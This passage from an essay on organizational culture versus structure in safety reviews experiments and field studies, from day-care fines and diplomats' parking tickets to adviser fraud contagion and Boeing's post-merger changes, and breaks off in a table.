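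Of the 60 pairs who received no special advice, 30 percent agreed on a general principle, and nearly all the others agreed only on a numerical rule. The two groups did about equally well before the change. Afterward, pairs with principles earned an average of 1,752 points, compared with 1,348 for pairs with only rules. Both partners in pairs with principles more often did what they thought their agreement required, though these pairs were not clearly better at agreeing on what it required in a new situation.

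These pairs chose their principles, so they may just have been more thoughtful or more trusting. To test whether principles caused the better results, the experimenters randomly assigned the other 61 pairs to get a short message suggesting that they think about principles for the unknown second part. The share of pairs with a principle rose to 85 percent. Before the change, the experimenters asked every player how they would act in three possible versions of the new game. Sellers in pairs that got the message more often planned to deliver the top quality. But after the change, these pairs earned almost the same as pairs that didn't get the message.

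The pairs ran into trouble over price. In 39 of the nudged pairs, the seller began the second part at top quality. In 21 of these, the buyer paid at least what the seller expected, and quality averaged 9.4 over the remaining 12 rounds. In the other 18, the buyer paid less than the seller expected, and quality fell to an average of 6.6. Gibbons and colleagues point out that both players gain from making their combined payoff as large as possible but have opposite interests in how to divide it. The fair price was also harder to calculate after the change.

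The experimenters offer two explanations for the lack of a long-run gain. Principles may not improve performance, in which case the difference among the pairs without a nudge came from something else about those pairs. Or the nudge may have produced poor principles. Nudged pairs with principles rated their agreements as less clear than other pairs with principles did, and promises came up in only 5 percent of their chats, compared with 18 percent for the other pairs. I find the second explanation plausible because the nudge changed sellers' choices, but the experimenters reached it after seeing the results.

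The experiment is therefore good evidence that people with identical payoffs can reach very different understandings, but weak evidence that a few sentences of advice from an outsider can improve those understandings. The failure over price probably has a parallel in safety. Engineers and managers may all accept "safety first", and so agree that a doubtful part should not ship, but still disagree about whose budget pays for the delay.

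### A values programme at a trucking company

A study of a large American trucking company came closer to testing a change in culture with structure and incentives held fixed. The company was introducing lean management, an approach based on Toyota's, one site at a time. In the first of five phases, it taught teamwork, collective responsibility and the empowerment of front-line workers, but did not change drivers' pay or formal working practices. *The Real Effects of Relational Contracts* (Blader, Gartenberg and colleagues, 2015) compared sites that had and had not begun this phase, using data on 3,179 drivers at 73 sites.

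Drivers at the sites with the new culture left their engines idling less and wasted less fuel in total. The gap between their actual and achievable miles per gallon was also smaller, but that difference was only marginally significant. They also gave more positive answers in a survey of attitudes to work. One supervisor said he "used to be hard as rock" with his team and now felt like a sponge.

The company did not assign the programme at random, but managers said that after a pilot, they scheduled it to reduce travel for the regional staff who ran it. If they were right, the order of sites was close to random. The comparison was still between different sites at one time, and Blader and colleagues call the results incomplete.

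*The Contingent Effect of Management Practices* (Blader, Gartenberg and Prat, 2015) reports a second study at the same company, a randomized experiment covering 143 sites and about 5,000 drivers. Some sites began posting every driver's performance scores for colleagues to see. Averaged over all the sites, the postings had no detectable effect. Compared with posting nothing, posting scores with names improved fuel-efficiency scores by 4.5 percent at sites with the old, individualistic culture but worsened them by 10.7 percent at sites with the new culture. The improvement was less certain than the deterioration, and in one of the main estimates it was not statistically significant. Posting scores under employee numbers instead of names made no clear difference at either kind of site.

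The best drivers at the new-culture sites cut back significantly, according to *Performance management and workplace culture*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights. The researchers suggest that these drivers did not want to embarrass their teammates. The company's managers stopped the postings when they saw the results.

The experiment randomized the postings but not the culture, so something else about the new-culture sites, such as their larger size, may have made drivers there dislike public rankings. Culture is still the most likely explanation, because Blader and colleagues got similar results on three of the four measures when they repeated the analysis on 82 sites matched for size, typical trip length and earlier driving performance. They also found the same pattern when they sorted sites by how collectively minded drivers were in the survey, but not when they sorted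 them by satisfaction with pay and benefits.

The change went slightly beyond culture, because drivers also gained some small decision rights when they began to run meetings in place of managers and reorganize the dock as they chose. Formal incentives were already weak, since drivers earned an hourly wage and promotion usually depended on seniority. On the conditional view, culture should matter most when incentives are this weak, and the studies don't show whether the new values would have survived a large bonus for beating colleagues.

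### Firms that only look alike

The main objection to explaining productivity gaps by culture is that the firms may only seem similar. The better unit may have a more capable manager, machines in better repair or workers with skills that no data set records. A researcher who calls the unexplained difference "culture" is only labeling what the data leave out. Gibbons and Henderson accept that some firms may lag because the relational contracts they need are too expensive or unworkable, for reasons nobody has measured.

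The comparison of 41 food units does little to answer this, because it controls only for what the researchers could observe. Large surveys help a little. In *What Drives Differences in Management?*, Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues (2017) surveyed 32,000 American plants and found that 40 percent of the variation in management practices was between plants of the same firm, so common ownership evidently doesn't make practices uniform. But the survey covered structured practices, which are largely formal. These accounted for only about a fifth of the spread in productivity, and the survey gives no grounds for attributing the rest to culture.

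The buyer-seller experiment answers the objection better than the trucking studies do, because every pair faced the same payoffs, although the players' characters still differed. The trucking studies also help answer it, because the sites shared an owner, a pay system and a technology, and the researchers knew which sites had been through the values programme. Together, the experiment and the trucking studies make it hard to argue that behaviour simply follows from formal incentives, but they do not show how much of Syverson's twofold gap is explained by culture.

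A productivity gap also does not imply a safety gap. None of these studies compared accident rates, and the trucking measures concerned fuel and engine wear. Productivity can even rise because a plant has become more dangerous, since a factory that halves its inspections produces the same output with less labour and looks more efficient until something fails. Careful practices may also be harder to copy than efficient ones because their results are harder to see. Drivers can see a new fuel score every week, but a crew that stops work over a doubtful valve may never learn whether it prevented anything.

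## How structure, founding choices and hiring produce culture

Defenders of the reflection view say that copied practices fail because the organization copying them keeps its own structure. A factory can install Toyota's cord, but supervisors whose bonuses depend on daily output will still discourage workers from pulling it. Hopkins's book *Organising for Safety* (2019) makes this case with examples from the petroleum and mining industries and the Australian Air Force. It argues that decentralized organizations let profit and production take precedence over safety, and that centralized control of risk encourages careful habits, which Hopkins calls a culture of operational excellence. It also argues that campaigns aimed at "hearts and minds" seldom work because they ignore the structure that produces the culture.

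### From reporting lines to habits

A safety manager at one business unit of an oil company may formally answer to both the head of the unit and a safety chief at headquarters. But usually only one of them chooses her, sets her goals and appraises her work, according to Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo in *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* She will want that person's approval as well as a good appraisal. If that person is the head of the unit, who also answers for output and costs, the experts at headquarters become advisers whom the unit consults when it likes. Technical experts lose influence, and over time this becomes normal.

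If headquarters appoints and appraises her instead, she can oppose the head of the unit without risking her career. BP set up reporting lines like this after its 2010 blowout in the Gulf of Mexico.

Monteiro and colleagues support the first premise with fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at an oil and gas company, where they trace three safety problems to decentralization. They accept that decentralized companies can be safe, and claim only that such companies are more likely to make a lax decision somewhere when safety and production conflict. The fieldwork helps show how this happens, but not how much more often, because they chose the company for its highly decentralized safety function and had no centralized one to compare it with.

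Hopkins's clearest example of structure producing a culture is the railways' culture of punctuality. Before a fatal crash near Sydney in 1999, trains were supposed to arrive within three minutes of schedule. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, and there were many employees whose only job was to keep trains on time. A late driver faced an intimidating interview with a supervisor and, in extreme cases, a fine or a day's suspension. Drivers sped to make up time, which Hopkins counts among the causes of the crash.

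But a driver who faces a fine has a reason to speed whatever his colleagues believe. By Hopkins's definition, any structure that changes practices automatically changes culture. If culture instead means shared beliefs and expectations, the argument must also explain how structure changes those. Hopkins's explanation is that people dislike acting against their values, so employees who have to work safely gradually come to value safety. But as with seat belts, these beliefs might outlast the rules, which is a problem for the strict reflection view. Hopkins leaves room for this on the opening page of his book, quoted in SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure*, where he describes culture as determined "to a large extent" by structure.

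Hopkins supports the third premise with the example of BP's Texas City refinery, where workshops held a few months before the 2005 explosion taught staff to report warning signs. Staff soon became disillusioned because BP provided no extra resources for responding to the reports. The reflection view predicts this result when culture changes but structure doesn't. The conditional view also predicts it, since staff had no means of acting on what they had learned.

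Hopkins suggests that outside pressure shapes leaders' commitment to safety, so their beliefs are not the real cause even though leaders design structures. He observes that many chief executives now profess a passionate commitment to safety that their predecessors two generations ago apparently lacked. He doubts that executives have become morally better, and thinks it more likely that the public has become less forgiving of fatal accidents and that executives now have more reason to fear prosecution.

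### The same thesis in business and healthcare

Lorsch and Gandhi apply a similar argument to organizations in crisis in *Culture Is Not the Culprit*, which first appeared in the Harvard Business Review under the names Lorsch and McTague. They write that nearly everyone prescribed a change of culture for General Motors after its 2014 recall crisis, and for the US Department of Veterans Affairs after it kept veterans waiting months for care. They interviewed current or former chief executives of Ecolab, Delta, Ford and Novartis. They concluded, according to Modern Distribution Management's *Focus on Business Problems to Fix Culture*, that culture changes only when leaders first deal with the underlying business problems.

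Denison Consulting's *Fixing the Culture and the Business at the Same Time* draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same four companies, calling them powerful examples of how much culture change matters to a turnaround. Denison works on culture change, so it has an obvious interest in this reading, but interviews with four executives about their own companies can't rule it out.

Baker (2026), chair of England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which investigates risks to patients, puts the thesis more strongly. *Culture follows structure*, a signed article rather than an investigation report, calls culture "an emergent property of the structural conditions in which people work". He argues that if those conditions stay the same, culture reverts however staff are trained. On this view, employees who keep quiet about risks are adapting rationally to their situation, like the engineers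 at the silent firm in the reporting game.

Baker, who visited hundreds of National Health Service organizations as chief inspector of hospitals, writes that the strongest safety cultures were in places where accountability was clear, leaders asked hard questions and staff "genuinely believed that raising a concern would make a difference". He calls all of these structural features. But the last is a shared belief, and in the reporting game a belief of this kind distinguishes a firm that speaks up from a silent firm with the same structure. Baker also complains that the health service appointed "Freedom to Speak Up Guardians" without making it safe to speak up. A guardian is a formal post, so this could equally be a structural change that failed because the culture stayed the same. The thesis cannot be tested if a structural reform counts as real only once the culture has improved.

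### What founders leave behind

The reflection view is harder to defend if an organization's culture depends on structures it no longer has. Sociologists call the lasting effect of an organization's founding conditions "imprinting." They usually trace the idea to a 1965 essay by Arthur Stinchcombe, who argued that organizations tend to keep features of the period in which they began.

James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton studied imprinting in young Silicon Valley technology firms. Nearly all were at most ten years old when the researchers first visited, mostly in 1994 and 1995, and each had at least ten employees. The researchers asked a founder of each firm whether he or she had started with "an organizational model or blueprint in mind", and asked the current chief executive a parallel question about the present. They classified the answers by what would keep employees at the firm,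 what the firm would look for in recruits and how it would control the work. Five of the 36 possible combinations stood out.

| Founder's model | What keeps employees | What the firm looks for | What controls the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Challenging work | Long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Peers and culture |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | Fit with colleagues | Peers and culture |
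| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills for the task | Formal procedures |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills for the task | Direct supervision |

The founder's model predicted how heavily a firm relied on managers and administrators years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. This is good evidence of imprinting and makes it less likely that founders had merely adjusted their memories to fit the present.

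*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) used turnover data from 101 of the firms to show that more employees left when the founder's model changed, and that their departure hurt the firm's later performance. The departures seem to have been concentrated among the longest-serving staff, which suggests that the change alienated people who had grown used to the old model. If the problem had been recruits who joined expecting the old model and found a different one, the newest staff would have left instead.

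In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) followed 154 firms until June 2001, by which time 28 had failed. They counted a firm as failed if it closed, vanished or sold itself in circumstances that industry commentators regarded as a failure. Changing the founder's model roughly tripled a firm's risk of failure at any given time, after controlling for industry, revenue and other factors. Appointing an outsider as chief executive without changing the model had no appreciable effect.

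No firm with a commitment-model founder failed, but there were only about 11 of them. At the average failure rate, a group of that size would have no failures about one time in nine by chance.

Firms already in trouble may have been more likely both to change their model and to fail. The researchers found that only industry, revenue and age predicted a change, and they controlled for all three, but they accept they can't rule out other causes. In the turnover study, they didn't know when each firm had changed its model, so a firm might have changed it because people were leaving.

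A more important limitation for the dispute over culture is that the models in the Stanford research combine shared expectations with formal procedures, supervision and hiring criteria, so a change of model usually changes both culture and structure. The research shows that founding choices last, but not whether they last in people's beliefs or in formal rules.

### Who joins and who leaves

Hiring is one way a founder's preferences can persist in a workforce. The psychologist Benjamin Schneider called this process attraction-selection-attrition. A founder sets up a firm to pursue certain goals, and people who like those goals apply. Managers hire the applicants who seem to fit. Some recruits turn out not to fit, and they leave. The people who remain are more alike than the original applicants were, and they hire the next recruits. A plant that began with a cautious founder could therefore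 still have a cautious workforce decades later, even if nobody there had ever changed their mind about risk.

The departures in the Stanford research are consistent with this. When a firm's model changed, the people who had worked longest under the old one were the most likely to leave. But they may have left because they thought the firm had broken a promise, not because they were a different kind of person from those who stayed. Few of the founders planned to hire for fit, and most of the common models called for people with the right skills, whose views about safety may vary widely.

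Another weakness is that employees may become alike after they arrive. Training, imitation and fear of embarrassment would produce the same uniform workforce as selective hiring. To distinguish these effects from those of hiring, researchers would have to record people's attitudes when they apply and again after a year or two, and track who leaves.

Hopkins points out that the same person may be careful at work and take great risks with a hang-gliding club at the weekend, because the two groups have different norms. If conduct depends this much on the group, hiring cautious individuals will achieve less than Schneider's cycle implies.

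### How growth dilutes a culture

Rapid growth can change a culture even when nobody leaves and the pay scheme stays the same. If a firm starts with 100 people and doubles its staff every year, it has 800 people after three years, and the original 100 are one-eighth of the staff if nobody leaves. At 13 percent turnover a year, the average in the Stanford sample, about 66 of them would remain, or 8 percent of the staff.

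What matters for culture, though, is how many people hold the founding group's norm, and some recruits will hold it too. Let c be the share of staff who hold the norm, and s the share of recruits who already hold it when they arrive. The other recruits learn from whoever they happen to work beside. If that colleague holds the norm, they adopt it with probability t. Ignoring departures, half the staff of a doubling firm are new each year, so the share next year is

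c′ = ½c + ½[s + (1 − s)tc].

The table starts with everyone holding the norm. The figures for hiring (s = 0.3) and training (t = 0.6) are invented.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection or training | 50% | 25% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Selective hiring only | 65% | 48% | 39% | 30% |
| Training only | 80% | 64% | 51% | 0% |
| Both | 86% | 76% | 69% | 52% |

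Training works better than selective hiring at first, but it depends on having enough colleagues who still hold the norm, so by itself it only delays the decline. Selective hiring keeps agreement with the norm from falling below a certain level. A firm growing this fast therefore needs both to keep the norm, and even then it loses nearly a third of its initial agreement in three years.

Behaviour can change much more abruptly. In the reporting game without bonuses or protection, engineers raise a fault only if they put the chance of a colleague's support above 75 percent. Suppose they estimate that chance correctly, and that the people who hold the norm are the ones prepared to speak up. In the firm with both selective hiring and training, they would report faults in the second year, when 76 percent hold the norm, and stop in the third, when 69 percent do. Even those who still hold the norm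 would then keep quiet, although the firm's incentives had not changed.

### How quickly should the old culture fade?

Founders' models, hiring criteria and growth plans are all management decisions, so a defender of the reflection view can fairly call them structure. But they are past decisions. A firm that changes its hiring criteria today still employs the people it hired under the old ones, and they will train many of the new recruits. Someone who knew only the firm's present structure and incentives could therefore be badly wrong about its culture.

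Hopkins would probably reply that this matters little, because culture changes soon after structure does, as he thinks it did at Shell's Korean shipyard. He accepts that a whole culture doesn't change overnight, but dismisses the consultants' estimate of five to seven years as "nonsense".

The Stanford turnover figures might explain the longer estimate. At 13 percent turnover, it takes five years for half of the people present at a reorganization to leave. At 26 percent, it takes a little over two.

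Researchers could use this difference to test the two accounts. If only present structure matters, conduct should change within weeks or months of the new rewards taking effect, among veterans and recruits alike, and no faster at sites with high turnover. If the culture depends on the old staff, conduct should change faster at those sites. But if newcomers learn the old norms from their colleagues, the old conduct could survive even after most of the original staff have left. Researchers would have to date the reform from when authority or rewards actually changed. NASA's safety office of 1986 would be a poor test because it had so little authority over the programmes.

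A slow change after a real reform would be strong evidence against the strict reflection view, but a fast change would not be strong evidence for it. When a shipyard sacks a manager over a death, it changes the penalties other managers face and also what every worker expects the others to do the next time a job looks dangerous. Either could explain a sudden improvement. Finding out which one did would require checking whether the new conduct lasts after the threat of dismissal has gone.

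## What happens to norms when incentives or colleagues change

A manager can test whether a penalty has changed people's beliefs by removing it and seeing what they do. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tried this at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. They found that a fine made conduct worse and that it stayed worse after the fine ended.

The day-care centres closed at four in the afternoon, but some parents came late, and a teacher had to wait with their children. The contract set no penalty for lateness. Gneezy and Rustichini counted late arrivals for four weeks, then had six randomly chosen centres fine parents 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child collected ten or more minutes late. After 12 weeks the centres cancelled the fine, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks. The table gives the average number of late parents per centre each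 week.

| | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced it | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

One explanation is crowding out, in which a payment or penalty weakens another motive for good conduct. Parents may have seen the teacher's wait as a favour they shouldn't abuse. Once it had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked, and they kept treating it as a service after the fine was removed. In a related experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer 50 questions from an IQ test. Those who were also offered a tenth of a shekel for each correct answer did worse than those offered only the flat fee.

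The other explanation is that the fine taught parents that a small charge was the worst they could expect for coming late, and they still knew this after the fine ended. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they came late too often, and some may have feared that the centre would expel their child. This explanation doesn't involve a norm of consideration. Gneezy and Rustichini say their data can't rule out either explanation.

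Both explanations pose a problem for the strict reflection view. The same centres charged no fine in the first four weeks or the last four, yet late arrivals were more than twice as common in the last four. Parents had changed their minds about what lateness meant or how the manager would respond, and nobody could have inferred that change from the rules then in force. However, four weeks is a short period from which to conclude that the damage was lasting, and the parents were customers of the centres rather than members of the organization.

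Fines do not always have this effect. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a fine for late collection at 32 municipal centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris. Late collections fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, after the fine began. Fewer than 1 percent of collections had been late before the fine, which suggests that it did not destroy an already strong norm of punctuality.

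Deschamps and Pénin credit the fine's design. Parents sat on the working group, the town stressed the nuisance to staff rather than the cost, and the charge rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. In extreme cases, the town could also exclude a child. Parents in Asnières therefore had no reason to think a fine was the worst that could happen, so the result fits the second explanation of Haifa as well as the first. The town changed everything at once and the study compares one year with the next, so it can't show which feature mattered. But a company that charges its plants a small fixed sum for each overdue inspection would be copying the design of Haifa's fine, and its plant managers might budget for the delays.

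### Diplomats who could ignore parking tickets

In Haifa, the effects of the norm and the fine are hard to separate because the fine seems to have changed the norm. New York offered a cleaner comparison, because until late 2002 diplomats at the United Nations could ignore parking tickets without legal consequence. In *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, Fisman and Miguel (2007) compared diplomats from 149 countries, who ran up more than 150,000 unpaid tickets, worth over $18 million, between November 1997 and the end of 2002. Egypt's diplomats averaged 141 unpaid tickets each per year and Nigeria's 59, while those from Norway, Sweden and Canada averaged none.

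UN diplomats faced no penalty for leaving parking tickets unpaid, but those from countries that scored higher on a survey-based corruption index left more of them unpaid. This suggests that something other than penalties restrained some diplomats. After adjusting for the size of each mission, moving from Nigeria's corruption score to Norway's was associated with about 80 percent fewer unpaid tickets. The pattern held when Fisman and Miguel controlled for national income, region and government pay, and when they looked only at tickets issued at night and well away from the UN, when diplomats were probably not parking for work.

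Many countries were exceptions, and the simple correlation between corruption and tickets per diplomat was only 0.18. Kuwait had the most tickets per diplomat, at 249 a year, although its corruption score was better than average. Colombia and Ecuador had poor corruption scores but no unpaid tickets.

In October 2002 the city gained the power to remove the diplomatic plates from cars with three or more unpaid tickets. Unpaid tickets fell by more than 98 percent. Whether this made norms less important depends on how one measures the gap between countries. Suppose diplomats from one country averaged 50 tickets a year and those from another averaged 10. A 98 percent fall would leave them with 1 and 0.2. The first group would still get five times as many tickets, but the gap would shrink from 40 tickets a year to 0.8.

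Fisman and Miguel's estimates show this pattern, with no detectable change in the ratio between high-corruption and low-corruption countries. The estimate is imprecise, so the ratio could have shrunk a good deal. But the number of badly parked cars matters more to Manhattan drivers than the ratio, and norms made little difference to that number once the city enforced the rules. In the notation of the earlier test, the difference between f(S, C₁) and f(S, C₂) was large for one value of S and close to zero for another, as the conditional view predicts.

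Norms also seem to have weakened without enforcement. Diplomats collected more tickets the longer they stayed in New York. The proportional increase was fastest among those from low-corruption countries, and for them it came almost entirely before enforcement began. This suggests that they gradually learned what they could get away with. But when Fisman and Miguel compared each diplomat only with their own earlier record, the difference in the rate of increase between high-corruption and low-corruption countries was no longer statistically significant.

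The main threat to this interpretation is that some diplomats may have faced penalties at home. Fisman and Miguel searched 504 European news outlets and found only 25 stories on the subject, most of them about the general problem rather than the country's own diplomats. Diplomats who collected tickets early in their posting did not leave sooner. A former city official who dealt with the missions in the 1980s said that the missions rarely, if ever, punished anyone for parking tickets. This evidence suggests that penalties were rare, but it is not conclusive, because diplomats who expected trouble at home may have avoided getting tickets.

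A more important limitation here is that diplomats from the same country grew up under similar norms and also work in the same mission. The study therefore can't show whether a Norwegian diplomat parks legally because of a Norwegian upbringing or because of what colleagues at the mission would think. Only the second would be an effect of organizational culture.

### New colleagues under the same employer

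To separate the influence of colleagues from that of upbringing, researchers need people whose colleagues change while their employer's rules stay the same. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham (2015), in *Is Fraud Contagious?*, found such people in 483 mergers of American financial advisory firms between 1999 and 2011. They knew each adviser's branch and whether customers had made complaints of fraud or negligence that survived arbitration.

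Dimmock and colleagues compare advisers from the same firm who go through the same merger in different branches. Comparing whole firms would not work, because a firm with a bad record might seek out a certain kind of merger partner, and the new owner might change everybody's pay.

In the paper's example, one firm buys another, and both have branches in Boston and Chicago. After the merger, the two branches in each city combine. The buyer's Boston advisers have a history of fraud, and everyone else has a clean record. The acquired firm's advisers get new colleagues in both cities, but only those in Boston get colleagues with a history of fraud. If the acquired firm's Boston advisers then commit more fraud than its Chicago advisers, firm-wide incentives can't be the reason, because both groups left the same employer and joined the same new one.

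A simplified version of their equation shows how this works:

log-odds of misconduct = α + βN + controls

Here N is 1 if an adviser's new colleagues have an above-average rate of past misconduct and 0 otherwise. α has a separate value for each firm in each merger and accounts for anything that affects the whole firm, such as commission rates, compliance rules or sales targets like those at Wells Fargo. It is the same for Boston and Chicago, so subtracting one from the other cancels it out. The controls include each adviser's own record and the record of his old colleagues.

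The estimate of β was 0.33, so advisers whose new colleagues had an above-average rate of misconduct were 38 percent more likely to commit misconduct themselves in the next three years. Only 1.8 percent of advisers in the merger sample did so over that period, so the increase is less than one percentage point. The estimate is unlikely to be due to chance, because when Dimmock and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations that assigned advisers to random branches of their merged firm, the real estimate was more than seven standard deviations above the average simulated one.

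The cancellation works only for what is common to the whole firm, and a branch may have its own lax manager or weak controls. Dimmock and colleagues checked for this in several ways:

- Excluding supervisors from the sample barely changed the estimate, and a supervisor's history of fraud had no significant effect of its own.
- If the buyer's branch rules were responsible, the effect should have appeared mainly among advisers from the firm being bought. It was about as strong among the buyer's advisers.
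- The effect remained when they compared branches of the same firm in the same county.

These checks make a purely structural explanation difficult, but they do not establish that the advisers' norms changed. A new colleague can show an adviser how to trade a client's account excessively to earn commissions, and can mention that nobody has been caught. The adviser would then know a technique and consider it less risky, but might think no better of cheating clients. Dimmock and colleagues found a stronger effect when the new colleagues came from the larger branch, or when those with a record of misconduct were close to the adviser in age or of the same ethnicity. These differences suggest social influence, but the statistical support for them is weak, and people also learn techniques more readily from colleagues they resemble.

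Dimmock and Gerken, writing about the study in the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Team Building and Teamwork*, say that honest employees rarely improve dishonest ones. If they are right, a few careful people will improve a careless unit less than a few careless people will harm a careful one.

### Hiring, departures and customers

Misconduct at a firm can also rise or fall because its staff changes. *Employee Misconduct Declines Post-Merger*, an article about research by Heather Tookes and Emmanuel Yimfor, reports that disclosures of misconduct at acquired advisory firms fell by 17 to 22 percent in the three years after a merger. Tookes and Yimfor, who studied 510 deals between 2011 and 2020, attribute the fall largely to the departure of advisers with bad records, not to a new culture or stricter compliance. Many of those advisers continued to offend at high rates in their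 next jobs. If an executive had announced a culture programme at the time of the merger, people could easily have credited the programme with the fall.

A firm's average record may improve because offenders leave, even as peer influence worsens the conduct of advisers who share an office with the remaining offenders.

Sorting of this kind helps explain why differences between firms last. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2016) found in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* that 7 percent of American advisers had a record of misconduct, and that at some of the largest firms more than 15 percent did. About half of advisers lose their jobs after misconduct, according to a summary by Matvos and Seru, but other firms partly undo this discipline by hiring them. These firms tend to have worse misconduct records and to pay less.

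Egan and colleagues suggest that this difference may come from the firms' customers rather than their culture, although its persistence does look like attraction-selection-attrition. Misconduct is concentrated at firms that serve the general public, and in counties with elderly, less educated and high-income populations. Some firms may specialize in customers who are unlikely to notice bad advice, while others depend on a clean reputation to attract customers who would. If so, the two kinds of firm face different incentives, and the gap between them is little evidence either way on whether culture has an effect of its own.

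### Bankers and coin tosses

The merger study changed people's colleagues, but in *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) tried to change only which norms people had in mind. Employees of a large international bank tossed coins in private and reported the results, with up to about $200 at stake. Nobody could detect an individual lie, but honest reports across a group should show about 50 percent wins.

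Before the tosses, the researchers reminded some employees of their work at the bank. This group reported significantly more wins than would be expected by chance, while bankers without the reminder were honest on average. Similar reminders did not make students or employees in other industries more dishonest. The two groups of bankers came from the same employer and faced the same payoffs for lying, so neither hiring nor the rules of the task explains the difference. Cohn and colleagues conclude that the business culture of banking weakens the norm of honesty. Thinking about the bank may also have made employees think about bonuses, in which case the reminder brought formal incentives to mind as well as norms.

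Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, then repeated the experiment with other bankers. They tested 148 employees of a bank in the Middle East and 620 of a bank in Asia, according to the news site Inverse. Some people cheated after the reminder, but the group's dishonesty was not statistically significant. The Asian sample was much larger than the original one, so its size probably doesn't explain the different result.

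In a blog post about the study, Rahwan and Fasolo interpret the disagreement as a sign that banking culture varies between institutions and countries. That is plausible, and it would mean that the relevant norms belong to particular banks and not to banking as a profession. But the first result may have been a chance finding, and the two banks in the second study may have been unusually honest, since a bank that suspects its staff would cheat has good reason to decline. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* reports that the researchers approached 27 institutions, 14 of them investment banks, and that only two agreed, both commercial banks.

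To test whether culture explains the difference, researchers would have to first measure norms at several banks and then predict where the reminder will increase cheating. Until someone does this, the coin-toss experiments are weak evidence for either side.

### From small acts to accidents

Among these results, the merger study best supports the independence view, because conduct changed with colleagues while firm-wide incentives stayed the same. The parking study supports the conditional view, since norms mattered a great deal without enforcement and very little with it. The Haifa study fits neither view neatly, because both views treat incentives and culture as able to change separately, and the fine seems to have changed them together.

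The evidence from parking tickets probably overstates how well formal penalties work in safety, because parking violations are easy to detect. An officer can see an illegally parked car, and the city knows whose it is. When an engineer keeps quiet about a doubtful part, management has no comparable evidence and can't penalize the silence. Where lapses are this hard to detect, norms should affect behavior more than they did in Manhattan after 2002.

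Breaking a parking rule also differs from withholding a safety concern. A diplomat who parks by a hydrant knows it is wrong and does it for his own convenience, whereas Rocha gained nothing by holding back his e-mail and could not be certain that the wing was damaged. Someone who would never cheat at coin tosses may still stay silent in a meeting where everyone else seems satisfied. Honesty in small matters is therefore poor evidence of whether people will object to a launch, although it may be better evidence of whether they will falsify an inspection record.

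Small differences in individual conduct can greatly change the risk of an accident that requires several lapses at once. Suppose gas is released only if three people each skip a check on the same day, and each skips it on one day in ten, independently of the others. All three then skip it on one day in a thousand. If a worse norm leads each of them to skip it on two days in ten, all three skip it on eight days in a thousand.

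A shared norm can be even more dangerous, because it makes people skip checks on the same days. If the whole crew accepts that checks can wait when a shipment is late, and shipments are late one day in ten, the crew skips all three checks on those days. That is a hundred times the first crew's risk, although nobody skips checks more often. Fisman and Miguel, Cohn and colleagues, and Gneezy and Rustichini counted how often people misbehaved, not whether colleagues did so together. Dimmock and colleagues come closer by showing that misconduct spreads within a branch, but an adviser can cheat a client without anybody else's help.

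## Boeing after the McDonnell Douglas merger

Many people trace the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people in October 2018 and March 2019, to Boeing's 1997 merger with McDonnell Douglas, a rival aircraft maker. On this account, engineers ran Boeing before the merger, while McDonnell Douglas put finance first. McDonnell Douglas's executives took top positions in the merged company and brought their priorities with them. Boeing later rushed the MAX into service, and in January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of another MAX in flight.

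Boeing was nominally the buyer, but in Northwest Labor Press' *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011), a machinists' union spokesperson recalls the joke that "McDonnell Douglas bought Boeing with Boeing's money". Harry Stonecipher, McDonnell Douglas's chief executive, became Boeing's president and chief operating officer. In 2004 he told the Chicago Tribune that he had meant to change Boeing's culture, "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes this remark as a sign of what went wrong.

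In the laboratory mergers, the pay formula stayed the same when the firms combined, but at Boeing, beliefs, targets, jobs and reporting lines all changed, some together and some many years apart.

### What changed, and when

Boeing's new managers changed its goals almost immediately. In speeches and interviews in 1997 and 1998, Stonecipher said that Boeing would aim for double-digit profit margins, according to *Rough Landings*, an excerpt from the book *Turbulence* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010). In 1998 he also told employees to stop behaving like a family and become more like a team, and added, "If you don't perform, you don't stay on the team." He was trying to change the culture by telling employees how to think of one another, but he also gave them an incentive by warning that they could lose their jobs.

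Other changes were plainly structural. In 2001 Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago, away from many of its engineers. For the 787 Dreamliner, launched in 2003, it had outside partners design as well as make many of the parts. Between 2013 and 2019 it spent $43.1 billion buying back its own shares, a figure the House committee takes from economist William Lazonick. That is more than four times the $10 billion that an industry analyst estimated in 2011 for a completely new airliner.

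The government changed Boeing's structure too. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the certification work. A 2005 rule expanded the agency's power to delegate this work to whole organizations, and Boeing received such an authorization in 2009, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. More than 1,000 people at Boeing now inspect parts, approve designs and witness tests for the FAA, and Boeing pays their salaries.

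| Change | When | Culture or structure? |
|---|---|---|
| McDonnell Douglas executives take senior posts | 1997 | Structure, though they brought their beliefs with them |
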